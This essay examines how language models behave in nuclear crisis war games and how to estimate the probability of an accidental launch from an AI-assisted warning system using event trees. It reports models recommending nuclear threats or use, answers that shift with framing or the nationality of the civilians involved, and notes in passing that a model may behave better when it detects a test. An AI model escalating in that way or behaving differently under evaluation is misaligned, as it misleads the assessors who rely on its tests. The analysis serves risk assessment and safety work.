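In crises, Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of answers, more often than any other model, but it declined to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time. Answers to one kind of question are therefore not a reliable basis for calling a model "hawkish" or "dovish".

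The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' answers depended heavily on which state they were advising. Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Answers that reproduce this doctrine may reflect Pakistani policy accurately without being good advice.

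Framing mattered less. When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

The benchmark's figure of less than 2 per cent for nuclear use seems irreconcilable with Payne's 95 per cent, but Payne counts games and the benchmark counts answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions. If a model uses nuclear weapons in a share *u* of its decisions, and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one use in a game is

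1 − (1 − *u*)<sup>31</sup>

This comes to 47 per cent at *u* = 2 per cent and 96 per cent at *u* = 10 per cent. According to the forum post, even the most aggressive of Payne's models chose tactical use or higher in no more than 11 per cent of its actions. Per decision, Payne's models chose nuclear weapons perhaps five times as often as those in the benchmark, rather than fifty times.

### Whether simple instructions reduce escalation

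Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated a simplified version of the 2024 eight-nation game to see whether users without technical training could restrain a model. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, as a hard case. In the original study, GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model not trained on people's ratings of its answers.

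The first remedy was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Reducing it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33 (48 per cent). The second was to ask the model to write down its private thoughts before acting. An instruction that mentioned de-escalation cut the score by 57 per cent, while one that mentioned only balancing aims and risks cut it by 28 per cent. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

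Lowering a language model's temperature makes it more restrained only if restraint is already its most likely answer. At temperature *T*, the chance of each possible output is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose a model chooses between "wait", with a probability of 60 per cent, and "attack", with 40 per cent. At *T* = 0.5, the chance of "attack" falls to 31 per cent, and it approaches zero as *T* does. If the original probabilities were reversed, the same change would raise the chance of "attack" to 69 per cent and eventually to near certainty. An assessor who tests a tool only at a low temperature may therefore be reassured by consistent answers that are wrong.

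Elbaum and Panter's results do not establish their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one model, with ten simulations for each setting, and the nations still escalated over the 14 days. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation prompt, but there had been only about six in the ten original simulations. The score also doesn't measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so a tool that always recommended doing nothing would score very well. A different prompt could probably make a model more warlike, if fifty words are enough to make it more peaceful.

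### From the game to a real crisis

A fixed menu of answers can force a model to choose something it would not otherwise recommend. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others. They usually combined the listed options or attached a condition, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. At least one of two expert coders matched 28 of the 40 alternatives to the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The menu therefore explains little of the escalation in the benchmark. But it badly distorts the arms-control results, because models rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

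The scoring is a more serious problem for Payne's games. Each turn, the side that acted higher on the escalation ladder gained territory roughly in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Acting higher was therefore better whatever the other side did, apart from the forces lost in the fighting and the risk that both sides would launch everything at once. The rules offered no reward for peace, so a concession only gave territory away, whereas real leaders who back down may save their country from destruction.

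League and Dawson's own games suggest that such rules matter. In their first two versions, models playing two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute chose their own aims, wrote their moves freely and found ways to avoid war. In the third version, the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson present this as a hypothesis because they played each version only a few times. Panda and Reddie offer a different explanation, that models learn from strategic writing that contains much about threats and resolve but little about how to accept a defeat.

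Both explanations could be true. If training texts were the main cause, models should escalate in most games, but they do not. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) describes a simulated Cuban Missile Crisis in which 93 per cent of 60 runs ended in de-escalation. The models may have repeated the ending they knew from history. League and Dawson saw something similar in Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events. A historical crisis is therefore a poor test of how a model would handle a new one.

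Comparisons with people are also inconclusive. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of business students who were given the same briefings and menus of actions in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. The second-round agreement was no better than chance, because each menu had three to six options and a random choice would have matched the students' choice 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

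Although students differ from heads of government, a model that cannot imitate students is unlikely to imitate a rival's leader. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a George Mason University report on a war game about defending the Arctic, found that current models make a state behave too rationally because they can leave out a leader's psychology, a regime's interests and political volatility. For predicting what people would do, Panda and Reddie are right that games between models are no substitute for human players. But a government that buys a model to advise its officers also needs to know how the model behaves, and games can help show this.

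None of these tests included the staff who would work with a model in service. A staff officer might delete a reckless option before anyone senior saw it, but might also accept it because of automation bias, or write the instructions that produced it. The published rates therefore measure what a model proposes, which could be more or less dangerous than what a headquarters would do with the proposal.

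Finally, the tested models are out of date. Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4 and the benchmark used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic had released version 5.5 by November 2026. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, informally tested the newer models. In one scenario, a leader could save 1,000 civilians only by ordering a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same generation, did not show this pattern. A blog post with one wording per scenario is weak evidence about either model, but it is enough to show that results for one version may not apply to the next.

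These objections make the numbers unreliable as evidence. Payne's 95 per cent applies to three old models in a game that rewarded escalation, and the finding that models never make concessions may reflect rules under which conceding leads to defeat. Rankings of models by aggression are also unreliable, because they change with the subject and the version.

Models' inconsistent answers are still a reason for concern, because a tool that gives different answers to the same question is unreliable however artificial the question is. Newer models may be more consistent. The finding that goals, deadlines and wording affect models' behaviour also holds up, since it appears in studies with very different designs. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) supports relying on comparisons of the same model under different conditions, because its main experimental effects held within each model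 even though some models were far more belligerent than others to begin with.

It is also fairly well established that models treat nuclear threats as much more acceptable, or more likely, than nuclear use. The benchmark shows this for advice, and *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reports the same difference in forecasts about a real conflict involving Iran. Models rated nuclear threats there as plausible but a nuclear detonation as highly unlikely. This is only partly reassuring, because a threat can frighten a rival into striking first.

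### Testing a tool that drafts options

Suppose the contractor offers the minister an addition to the warning aid, a language model that reads each alarm and drafts possible responses for the head of government. The assessor should test that exact product, with its instructions, documents and settings, because published results for the underlying model may not apply. She also has to make sure the contractor cannot update it during the test.

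League and Dawson propose an experiment that would suit this case. It uses one model and one scenario, and varies only whether the model has a menu and whether it has a set goal. The table shows invented results for 100 runs in each cell.

| Illustrative share of runs that recommend a nuclear threat | Model sets its own goal | Model is told to prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 4% | 15% |
| Fixed menu | 6% | 18% |

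In this example, the goal adds 11 or 12 points and the list of options adds only 2 or 3. The minister would learn to worry more about the goal her officers give the tool than about the list of options. The assessor could vary the deadline, the names of the states and the wording in the same way. She should include false alarms and crises unlike any in history, because a model cannot answer those by repeating what happened in the past.

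The assessor needs enough runs to catch rare advice. If the tool recommends a nuclear threat in 10 per cent of runs, she has a 59 per cent chance of missing it in five runs, but only a 4 per cent chance in 30. More runs cannot replace more scenarios, though. Thirty answers to each of 40 scenarios make 1,200 answers about only 40 situations, so Jensen and colleagues treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. Repetition also cannot reveal a bias that affects every run. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. To find such a bias, the assessor has to compare the tool's answers with those from another source, such as experienced officers given the same scenarios.

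The most useful part of the test would involve the officers who are going to use the tool. The assessor could randomly assign half of them to work with it and half without it, then compare the options they send to their superiors, how long they take and how often they ask for another sensor reading. She should debrief the officers afterwards, because an officer may have followed good advice for a bad reason.

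The assessor's report should give the model version, the full prompts, the number of refusals and how often repeated runs agreed. It should state rates per decision as well as per game, and separate accidents introduced by the game program from choices the model made. A minister can act on a sentence such as "the tool recommended a nuclear threat in 12 per cent of runs without a deadline and 20 per cent with one" (the figures are illustrative). To estimate the chance of war from either figure, the assessor would also need to know how often such crises occur and what leaders do with the advice.

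If a model also acts as umpire, the report has to say so. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that such a model determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so the umpire can cause escalation. Matlin argues that no war game run with language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument from evidence that the use is safe. The games are still useful as stress tests. A tool that recommends a nuclear threat in response to a false alarm gives the minister good reason to reject it. If it never does, she has grounds to test it further but not to field it, particularly as a model may behave better when it detects a test.

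## Estimating the probability of an accidental nuclear launch

War games and model tests can show how a false alarm might lead to a launch, but not how often this would happen. The minister may still want a number to decide whether the warning aid is safe enough. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they judge the safety of a reactor that has never had a serious accident. They break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities.

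### A limit borrowed from reactor safety

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposed using the same method for nuclear command and control. Three weeks earlier, the American and Chinese leaders had jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saltini and Pan think this commitment does little to prevent an accident, because a person in control can still act on false information. They want states to agree first on a general goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then on a measurable limit, such as a probability of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year.

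Such a limit is performance-based, meaning that it sets the required result but leaves the method open. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of a skydiving rule that requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but lets the jumper use either a rip-cord or an automatic device. A nuclear-armed state could likewise meet the limit by improving its software, adding officers or giving up launch on warning.

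Reactor regulators adopted this approach gradually. According to Saltini and Pan, the early American rules mostly required back-up systems against accidents that regulators could foresee, without considering how likely each accident was. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study estimated those likelihoods with event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and follows it forward through each safeguard. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

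After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, investigators recommended wider use of these methods. By 1986 the commission had adopted the benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen, on average, less than once in a million years of reactor operation. In 1995 it issued a policy statement on using such estimates in regulation. New reactor designs later made many of the prescribed safety features irrelevant, which strengthened the case for regulating results.

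The proposed launch limit is ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark. If a country had 100 reactors that each just met the benchmark, it could expect one large release every 10,000 years. If all nine nuclear-armed states just met the launch limit, the world could expect one accidental launch about every 1.1 million years. But Saltini and Pan offer this limit only as an example and do not derive it from the harm a launch would do. One launch could start a war that killed far more people than any reactor accident, so the launch limit may need to be more than ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark.

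The reactor precedent is also less settled than it was in 2024. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power’s new rule book* (2026) explains that American law now requires reactor regulation to be "efficient", and raises the question of whether the commission's probabilistic methods will still apply. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises initiatives that would lower established safety thresholds so that companies can build reactors faster, partly to power AI. A numerical limit depends on the government's willingness to uphold it, and no outside regulator could withdraw a state's permission to operate nuclear weapons.

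Saltini has proposed other versions of the idea. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), Saltini proposed scoring AI models by risk and placing a moratorium on using the high-risk ones in nuclear command. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), Saltini called for thresholds that depend on the model's technical properties, the task it performs, and the human control and back-up systems around it. The 2025 brief gives no numerical threshold. Its principle is that an AI failure should never have catastrophic consequences. Taken literally, this is stricter than any probability limit, and no warning aid could meet it, because there is always some chance that every safeguard fails.

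Governments have not publicly taken up the proposal. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* warned that AI was entering nuclear systems without the frameworks needed to manage the consequences. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed framework sets no limit on the probability of a launch.

### An event tree for the warning aid

Saltini and Pan sketch an event tree that begins when an AI system produces false threat data. Other systems may correct the data automatically, or officers may find the error by checking the original sensor readings. If both safeguards fail, the false data travel up the chain of command and become the basis for a recommended strike.

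For the warning aid, the initiating fault is a false threat assessment, in which the aid reports a probable attack although there is none. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens twice a year. The other sensors fail to correct the error with probability 0.01, the officers then miss it with probability 0.05, and the head of government orders a launch with probability 0.001. The expected number of accidental launches per year is

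2 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000001

This is 1 in 1,000,000, ten times the proposed limit. At such low values, the expected number of launches is almost equal to the probability of at least one.

Each probability in the tree is conditional on the earlier failures. The 0.05 is the chance that officers miss an error that the other sensors have already failed to correct. Officers will probably miss a larger share of these errors than of errors in general, since no radar reading contradicts the aid. The general miss rate would therefore be too low to use in the tree.

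The limit also applies to all initiating faults together. The warning aid's tree covers only one of them, but an intruder could also forge an alarm, a computer chip could fail, or someone could mistake an exercise for an attack. If there were ten equally dangerous faults, each would have to stay below 1 in 100,000,000 a year. An analyst can include only the faults she has thought of, so the total is likely to be too low even if every number in it is right.

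### When safeguards fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. For example, officers might come to rely on the aid, raising the probability that they miss one of its errors from 0.05 to 0.5. If engineers have also connected the other sensors to the aid's data, the probability that those sensors fail to correct an error could rise from 0.01 to 0.1. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

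| Step | Separate safeguards | Safeguards that depend on the aid |
|---|---|---|
| False threat assessments per year | 2 | 2 |
| Other sensors fail to correct the error | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Officers miss the error | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Head of government orders a launch | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Accidental launches per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The risk is now a hundred times higher and a thousand times the limit, although the aid is no less accurate. If the contractor made the aid ten times more accurate, so that it gave one false assessment every five years, the risk would fall to 1 in 100,000. That is still ten times the risk from the less accurate aid with separate safeguards.

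Dependence matters more than accuracy because it can weaken every safeguard at once, while a more accurate aid improves only one number in the tree. Dependence also sets a minimum that better safeguards cannot reduce. Let *c* be the chance that a shared weakness defeats both the sensors and the officers. If they otherwise fail independently, the chance that both fail is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.01 × 0.05

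With *c* = 0, this is 0.0005. With *c* = 0.001, it is about 0.0015, three times as high. Even if training eliminated all the officers' other mistakes, it would still be 0.001. To meet the limit with the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the chance that both fail must be below 0.00005, so the shared weakness could defeat them in no more than 1 of 20,000 false assessments. Testing each safeguard alone would not reveal a weakness that rare or show that it was shared.

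A false alarm in 1979 shows the value of separate safeguards. Someone mistakenly loaded military exercise tapes into the American warning computers, as Hellman recounts in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter of Scouras's *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2021). An aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 220 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when the aide called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches. Those systems could expose the error because the tapes had not affected them. If a single program had supplied every display, they might all have shown 2,200 missiles.

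A crisis can also be a common cause. In calm periods, American officers looked for confirmation from both satellites and radar. But Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, found that NORAD in effect gave intelligence about an opponent's intentions the same weight as either type of sensor. Any two of the three were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a tense period, when a mistake was most dangerous, the intelligence already pointed to an attack, so a false signal from one type of sensor could be enough without confirmation from the other.

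An event tree can hide this effect if the analyst uses yearly averages. Suppose a crisis is under way 1 per cent of the time, and the three probabilities rise to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 during a crisis. Multiplying the average probabilities gives about 1 launch in 420,000 years. Calculating the risk separately for calm and crisis periods, then adding the two, gives about 1 launch in 10,000 years. Using averages understates the risk by a factor of about 40 because all three safeguards are weak at the same time during a crisis.

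*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) lists avoiding a single shared vulnerability among the safeguards that military AI could adopt from nuclear command. It is hard to know whether two safeguards are independent, because two programs from different companies may have learned from the same simulated attacks, and two officers may have taken the same training course. The analyst has to count the safeguards and also trace where each one gets its information.

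### Earlier models of launch on a false alarm

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to fill in such a tree with historical data. They estimated the annual probability that the United States or Russia would launch because it mistook a false alarm for an attack by the other. They call this "inadvertent" war, but a launch caused by a false alarm is accidental escalation.

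Their fault tree starts from the launch and works back. The model multiplies the probabilities of conditions that must all hold and adds the rates of routes that would each be enough on their own. The routes follow American warning procedure. A signal from one type of sensor leads to a Missile Display Conference. If a second type seems to confirm it, officers hold a Threat Assessment Conference, and if they have high confidence in the warning, they hold a Missile Attack Conference to put the launch decision to the president.

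Each year from 1977 to 1983, there were between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences and either zero or two Threat Assessment Conferences. The illustrative rate of two false assessments a year for the warning aid therefore matches the worst years in this record. The United States is not known to have ever held a Missile Attack Conference. NORAD stopped releasing the figures in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues assumed that these rates still applied and that Russian procedures were roughly equivalent.

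In the model, a crisis makes a launch more likely because, during one, an alarm from a single type of sensor can reach the president if officers cannot explain it in time. Barrett and colleagues counted only the Cuban Missile Crisis for their most likely rate of one crisis in 50 years, and used a range of none to three in the same period. They assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. At historical alarm rates, a three-week crisis would include 2 to 15 such alarms.

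The time available then becomes very important. If officers need *y* minutes on average to explain a false alarm and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the model puts the chance that the alarm is still unexplained at

e<sup>−*w*/*y*</sup>

Barrett and colleagues considered 3.5 minutes the most likely value of *y*. At that value, about 1 per cent of false alarms would remain unexplained if a government had 16 minutes to decide, rising to about 40 per cent if it had 3.25 minutes, which they considered the most likely time available to an American government facing an apparent submarine attack in a crisis.

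Barrett and colleagues were unsure of nearly every input, so they gave each one a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. The table shows the annual probabilities in their June 2013 preprint.

| Assumption about leaders | Mean | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Would believe one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

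Even the lowest estimate, 0.001 per cent (1 in 100,000), is a hundred times Saltini and Pan's limit. If these estimates are roughly right, the United States and Russia far exceeded the limit long before anyone proposed an AI warning aid.

The totals are open to doubt because no leader has launched on a false alarm, so the model needs a probability for something that has never happened. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely in a crisis, which gives an average of one in two. For calm periods they had one relevant case. In 1995 Russia's warning system registered a Norwegian scientific rocket as a possible American missile, and Russian leaders decided not to respond. Their formula then gives an average of one in three. These averages reflect how little is known about what leaders would do, more than any evidence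 that they are reckless.

Replacing the illustrative 0.001 with one in three in the warning aid's tree would raise the risk with separate safeguards from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 3,000. Nobody has evidence that could settle whether 0.001 or one in three is closer to the truth.

Barrett and colleagues recognise that the data are old and that their crisis rate may be too high for relations after the Cold War. They also left out many ways the system could fail, which would make the estimate too low. They assumed that the inputs were uncorrelated, apart from a few links they specified, such as the effect of a crisis. As the warning aid shows, this assumption can hide most of the risk.

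The comparisons between policies are more useful than the totals, because much of the uncertainty about how leaders would react cancels out when risks are compared. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each could be sure that the other had done so, the median annual probability would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. If only one did so, the probability would fall to 0.5 per cent. Taking both countries' forces off alert half the time, at moments the other could not detect, would also reduce it to 0.5 per cent.

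Hellman used simpler reasoning to reach a similar total. He put the annual probability of a major nuclear war from any cause at about 1 per cent, with a range from a third of 1 per cent to 3 per cent. If it were only 0.1 per cent, he argues, the world could expect about a thousand years, and perhaps 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis, before a war became likely. He thinks at least one of those crises would probably lead to war sooner. His agreement with Barrett and colleagues only weakly supports either estimate, because they took their crisis rate from his earlier work.

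Hellman makes a stronger case for the method than for the total probability it produces. The supersonic airliner Concorde had a perfect safety record until its only fatal crash, in 2000. But its tyres had failed between 10 and 100 times as often as those of other airliners, and more than 10 per cent of its tyre failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the crash, a tyre burst and ruptured a tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. Investigators could have seen the first two steps, the tyre failure and the punctured tank, in the record and corrected them without knowing the probability of a crash.

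The probabilities of later steps in a nuclear accident are much harder to estimate. During a confrontation at Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American general's order that might have led to fighting with Russian troops. Hellman suggests, only as a starting point, a 50 per cent chance that another general in his position would have obeyed, because one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking. Two people are far too small a sample for a reliable estimate.

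In *A model for the probability of nuclear war*, Baum, De Neufville and Barrett (2018) extended the approach to a wider set of scenarios. They did not calculate a total probability because they thought it would need more detailed analysis than one paper could provide. According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, published estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. A RAND report by Barrett found no consistently used American method for assessing the risk of launch through misinterpretation.

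### What the United States tests

US Strategic Command measures the reliability of nuclear command and control mainly to find out whether weapons would be launched when ordered. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Hayes (2026) examined the command's 2020 instruction on testing, which the Nautilus Institute obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The instruction defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid launch message and do everything needed to commit a weapon. This measure does not include the probability that crews launch because of a false alarm.

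Testers are supposed to begin each missile flight test with a practice launch message if possible. Twice a year, the US Air Force also runs simulated launches in which crews follow the whole procedure but stop just before a missile would fire. Other exercises test the radio link between airborne command posts and missile launch sites. The command grades a link green if it works at least 99 per cent of the time and red if it works less than 96 per cent of the time. These grades are much coarser than the proposed launch limit, although the two measure different things.

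Outsiders cannot judge how good the evidence is, because officials redacted the required number of tests and the statistical confidence levels. Each armed service also chooses how to calculate the figure, subject to the command's approval. The command leaves the result out of its estimate of whether a warhead will reach its target. In a hypothetical example, Hayes multiplies a 90 per cent chance that the weapon works by an 85 per cent chance that the crew receives and carries out the order, which gives a combined chance of 76.5 per cent. Planners who considered only the weapon would still estimate the chance at 90 per cent.

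The instruction has no measures for AI either. Hayes recommends adding measures of false alarm rates, resistance to deceptive inputs, the time people need to work with the software, and failures that several parts of the nuclear force would share. Strategic Command may have revised the instruction since 2020. Its public requirements, as Shanahan lists them, are that nuclear command be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring, and they include no numbers.

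Tests of launch reliability cannot replace tests for accidents, because the two aims can conflict. A crew that never questions a message will reliably carry out a valid order, but also a mistaken one. If the minister rewards only readiness to launch, she may weaken the safeguards in the event tree. A limit on accidental launches would correct this, but she would also have to check that valid orders were still carried out.

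### Objections to a numerical limit

People are the hardest part of the tree to quantify. Saltini and Pan accept that reactor methods handle human behaviour, organisations and safety culture poorly. They therefore want to keep what regulators call defence in depth, several layers of safeguards that are very unlikely to fail together, and to use the estimates to decide which layers to strengthen. This is reasonable for the officers, since testers can stage false alarms and count how many the officers believe. It does not help with the head of government, whose reaction to an apparent attack nobody can observe beforehand. The overload and blind spots that Slovic and Lin describe could also affect officers, advisers and the leader at the same time, which would make stress another common cause of failure.

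Unlike reactor parts, opponents adapt, and they can time an attack for when a back-up is unavailable. An intruder could wait until the radars were down before forging an alarm, and the illustrative 0.01 chance that other sensors fail to correct the error would then be close to 1. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their model, which assumes that terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a crisis. Saltini and Pan warn that AI systems are vulnerable to cyberattack, but their example tree deals with an AI's own mistake. Analysts can partly avoid the problem by estimating how likely an attempt is to succeed, which testers can investigate, without guessing how often opponents will try.

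A limit may also give false confidence. Suppose each of the four illustrative numbers in the warning aid's tree could be three times too high or too low. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 81,000,000, which is well below the limit, to about 1 in 12,000, which is about 800 times the limit. An official who wanted the aid approved could also bring the result below the limit by lowering the officers' assumed error rate from 0.05 to just under 0.005 and citing their excellent training.

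Hayes similarly fears that Strategic Command's figures could make a president too confident of controlling a nuclear war. He cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, who thought that communications during a nuclear attack involved too many uncertainties for a single probability to mean much. Saltini and Pan argue that the alternative, promising to keep a human in the loop, creates a false sense of security, because a state can keep the promise and still have a high risk of accident. They are right, but this does not make a poorly supported number any safer. The minister should at least see the range and the assumption that affects it most.

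Rivals could not check the minister's figure without seeing her software, sensor records and test results, which would help them defeat her warning system. Saltini and Pan reply that detailed rules about AI would also be exceedingly difficult to verify, and that states could more practically agree on broad safety goals. A number may be easier to agree on than detailed rules, but it would not be easier to verify. States could still exchange their methods without the data, for instance by explaining how they look for shared weaknesses. That might improve safety on both sides, but it would not prove that either had met the limit.

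A fixed limit can also reject an improvement. Suppose the minister's present system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental launch each year and the aid would reduce it to 1 in 10,000. The aid would fail the test by a factor of a thousand, but refusing it would leave the chance of an accidental launch ten times higher. Saltini and Pan's general goal, that AI should not increase the risk, would allow the aid. A government that adopted both the limit and the goal would need to decide what to do when they conflict. It could field the aid as a temporary improvement and keep working towards the limit, or give up launch on warning, which would remove most of the risk in the tree without any software.

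Saltini and Pan concede that states may find it "infeasible to confidently quantify the risks", or may conclude that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. Saltini and Pan still think the effort would be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are not enough. The concession is a large one because their proposal is built around a numerical limit. If nobody can estimate the risk to within a factor of a hundred, states cannot use that limit to decide whether the aid is acceptable.

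The event tree is still useful for comparing designs. In the illustrative case, keeping the sensors and officers independent of the aid cuts the risk by a factor of 100. That factor is the same however likely the head of government is to order a launch, provided the change does not affect that likelihood. The minister can therefore insist on separate safeguards without knowing how likely an accidental launch is.

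## Measuring risk before any disaster has occurred

Engineers usually estimate the probabilities in an event tree from records of past failures. As far as the public knows, no state has ever launched a nuclear weapon by accident, so nuclear command has no such record for the failure that matters most. The minister's analyst can still learn something from the absence of accidental launches, as well as from near misses, accidents in other industries and expert judgement, though none of these measures the risk directly.

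### What an empty record can show

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians therefore treat 3/*n* as the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate when no failures have occurred. The true rate could be higher, but then the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 per cent.

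The world has had at least two nuclear powers since the Soviet test of 1949, and no nuclear war has occurred in those 77 years. If each year counts as a trial, the upper limit on the annual risk is 3/77, or about 4 per cent. This record is good evidence against a constant annual risk of 5 or 10 per cent. It also counts against the top of the range calculated by Barrett and colleagues, a 7 per cent annual chance of a launch on a false alarm.

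The record is much less useful for telling lower rates apart. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would still be 46 per cent. At 0.01 per cent a year, it would be 99 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower rate by only about two to one, although the rates differ by a factor of 100.

The limit also assumes a constant rate. If the risk had been 20 per cent in 1962 and close to zero in every other year, a clean record would still have been likely. A selection effect weakens the evidence further, since a large enough war would have left few analysts to count the years. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for this. Nearly all of those years also passed without the AI systems that governments are now considering, so the record describes the baseline risk rather than how those systems would change it.

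### How much testing a low failure rate requires

Engineers can test the warning aid before any disaster has occurred. Suppose the contractor promises that the aid mistakes a harmless event, such as a satellite launch, for an attack less than once in 1,000 times. Supporting that claim with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 harmless events without a mistake. If the aid makes one mistake, the number rises to about 4,700. A computer could run that many simulations quickly, but the simulations have to be independent. Running 3,000 slight variations on one simulated satellite launch is closer to running a single trial than 3,000 independent ones.

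Saltini and Pan suggested a limit of less than one accidental launch in 10 million years. No test of the whole system could confirm that it meets this limit, because the test would require about 30 million system-years without a launch. A thousand warning centres would take 30,000 years to accumulate that much experience, and if they all ran the same software, they would share its faults.

The analyst can instead test each step of the event tree separately. If the other sensors corrected 300 out of 300 false assessments, she could put their failure rate below 0.01. If officers caught 60 out of 60 staged false alarms, she could put theirs below 0.05. A few hundred trials can then replace millions of years of observation, although none of them tests the head of government. But this works only if the tree includes every important step and every weakness the steps share.

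### Errors in the analysis itself

A calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters for very unlikely disasters. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

A risk report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of disaster if the analysis is sound. Suppose the event tree gives a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 a year, but the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously wrong, in which case the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of error then adds a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, ten times the calculated risk, so the overall risk is about 11 times the calculated one. If the analyst improved the design until the tree gave 1 in 10 billion, the overall risk would still be about 1 in 1,000,000.

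A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another study found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results it sampled from two leading journals, mostly from rounding and transcription. Neither figure comes from nuclear risk analysis, but there is little reason to think that secret assessments with few reviewers contain fewer mistakes. If the chance of a flaw were 1 in 100, the overall risk in the example would be about 100 times the calculated risk.

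Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, model and theory in risk assessments. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. A probability tree that treats dependent safeguards as independent contains a model error. An error of theory would be more basic, such as treating a leader's decision to launch as a random event with a stable probability if it did not behave like one.

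If the warning aid's tree contains an error, it is most likely in the model. In the earlier illustration, the risk was 1 in 1,000,000 a year with separate safeguards and 1 in 10,000 with dependent ones. An analyst who is 95 per cent sure that the safeguards are separate should put the risk at about 1 in 170,000 a year, six times the tree's figure.

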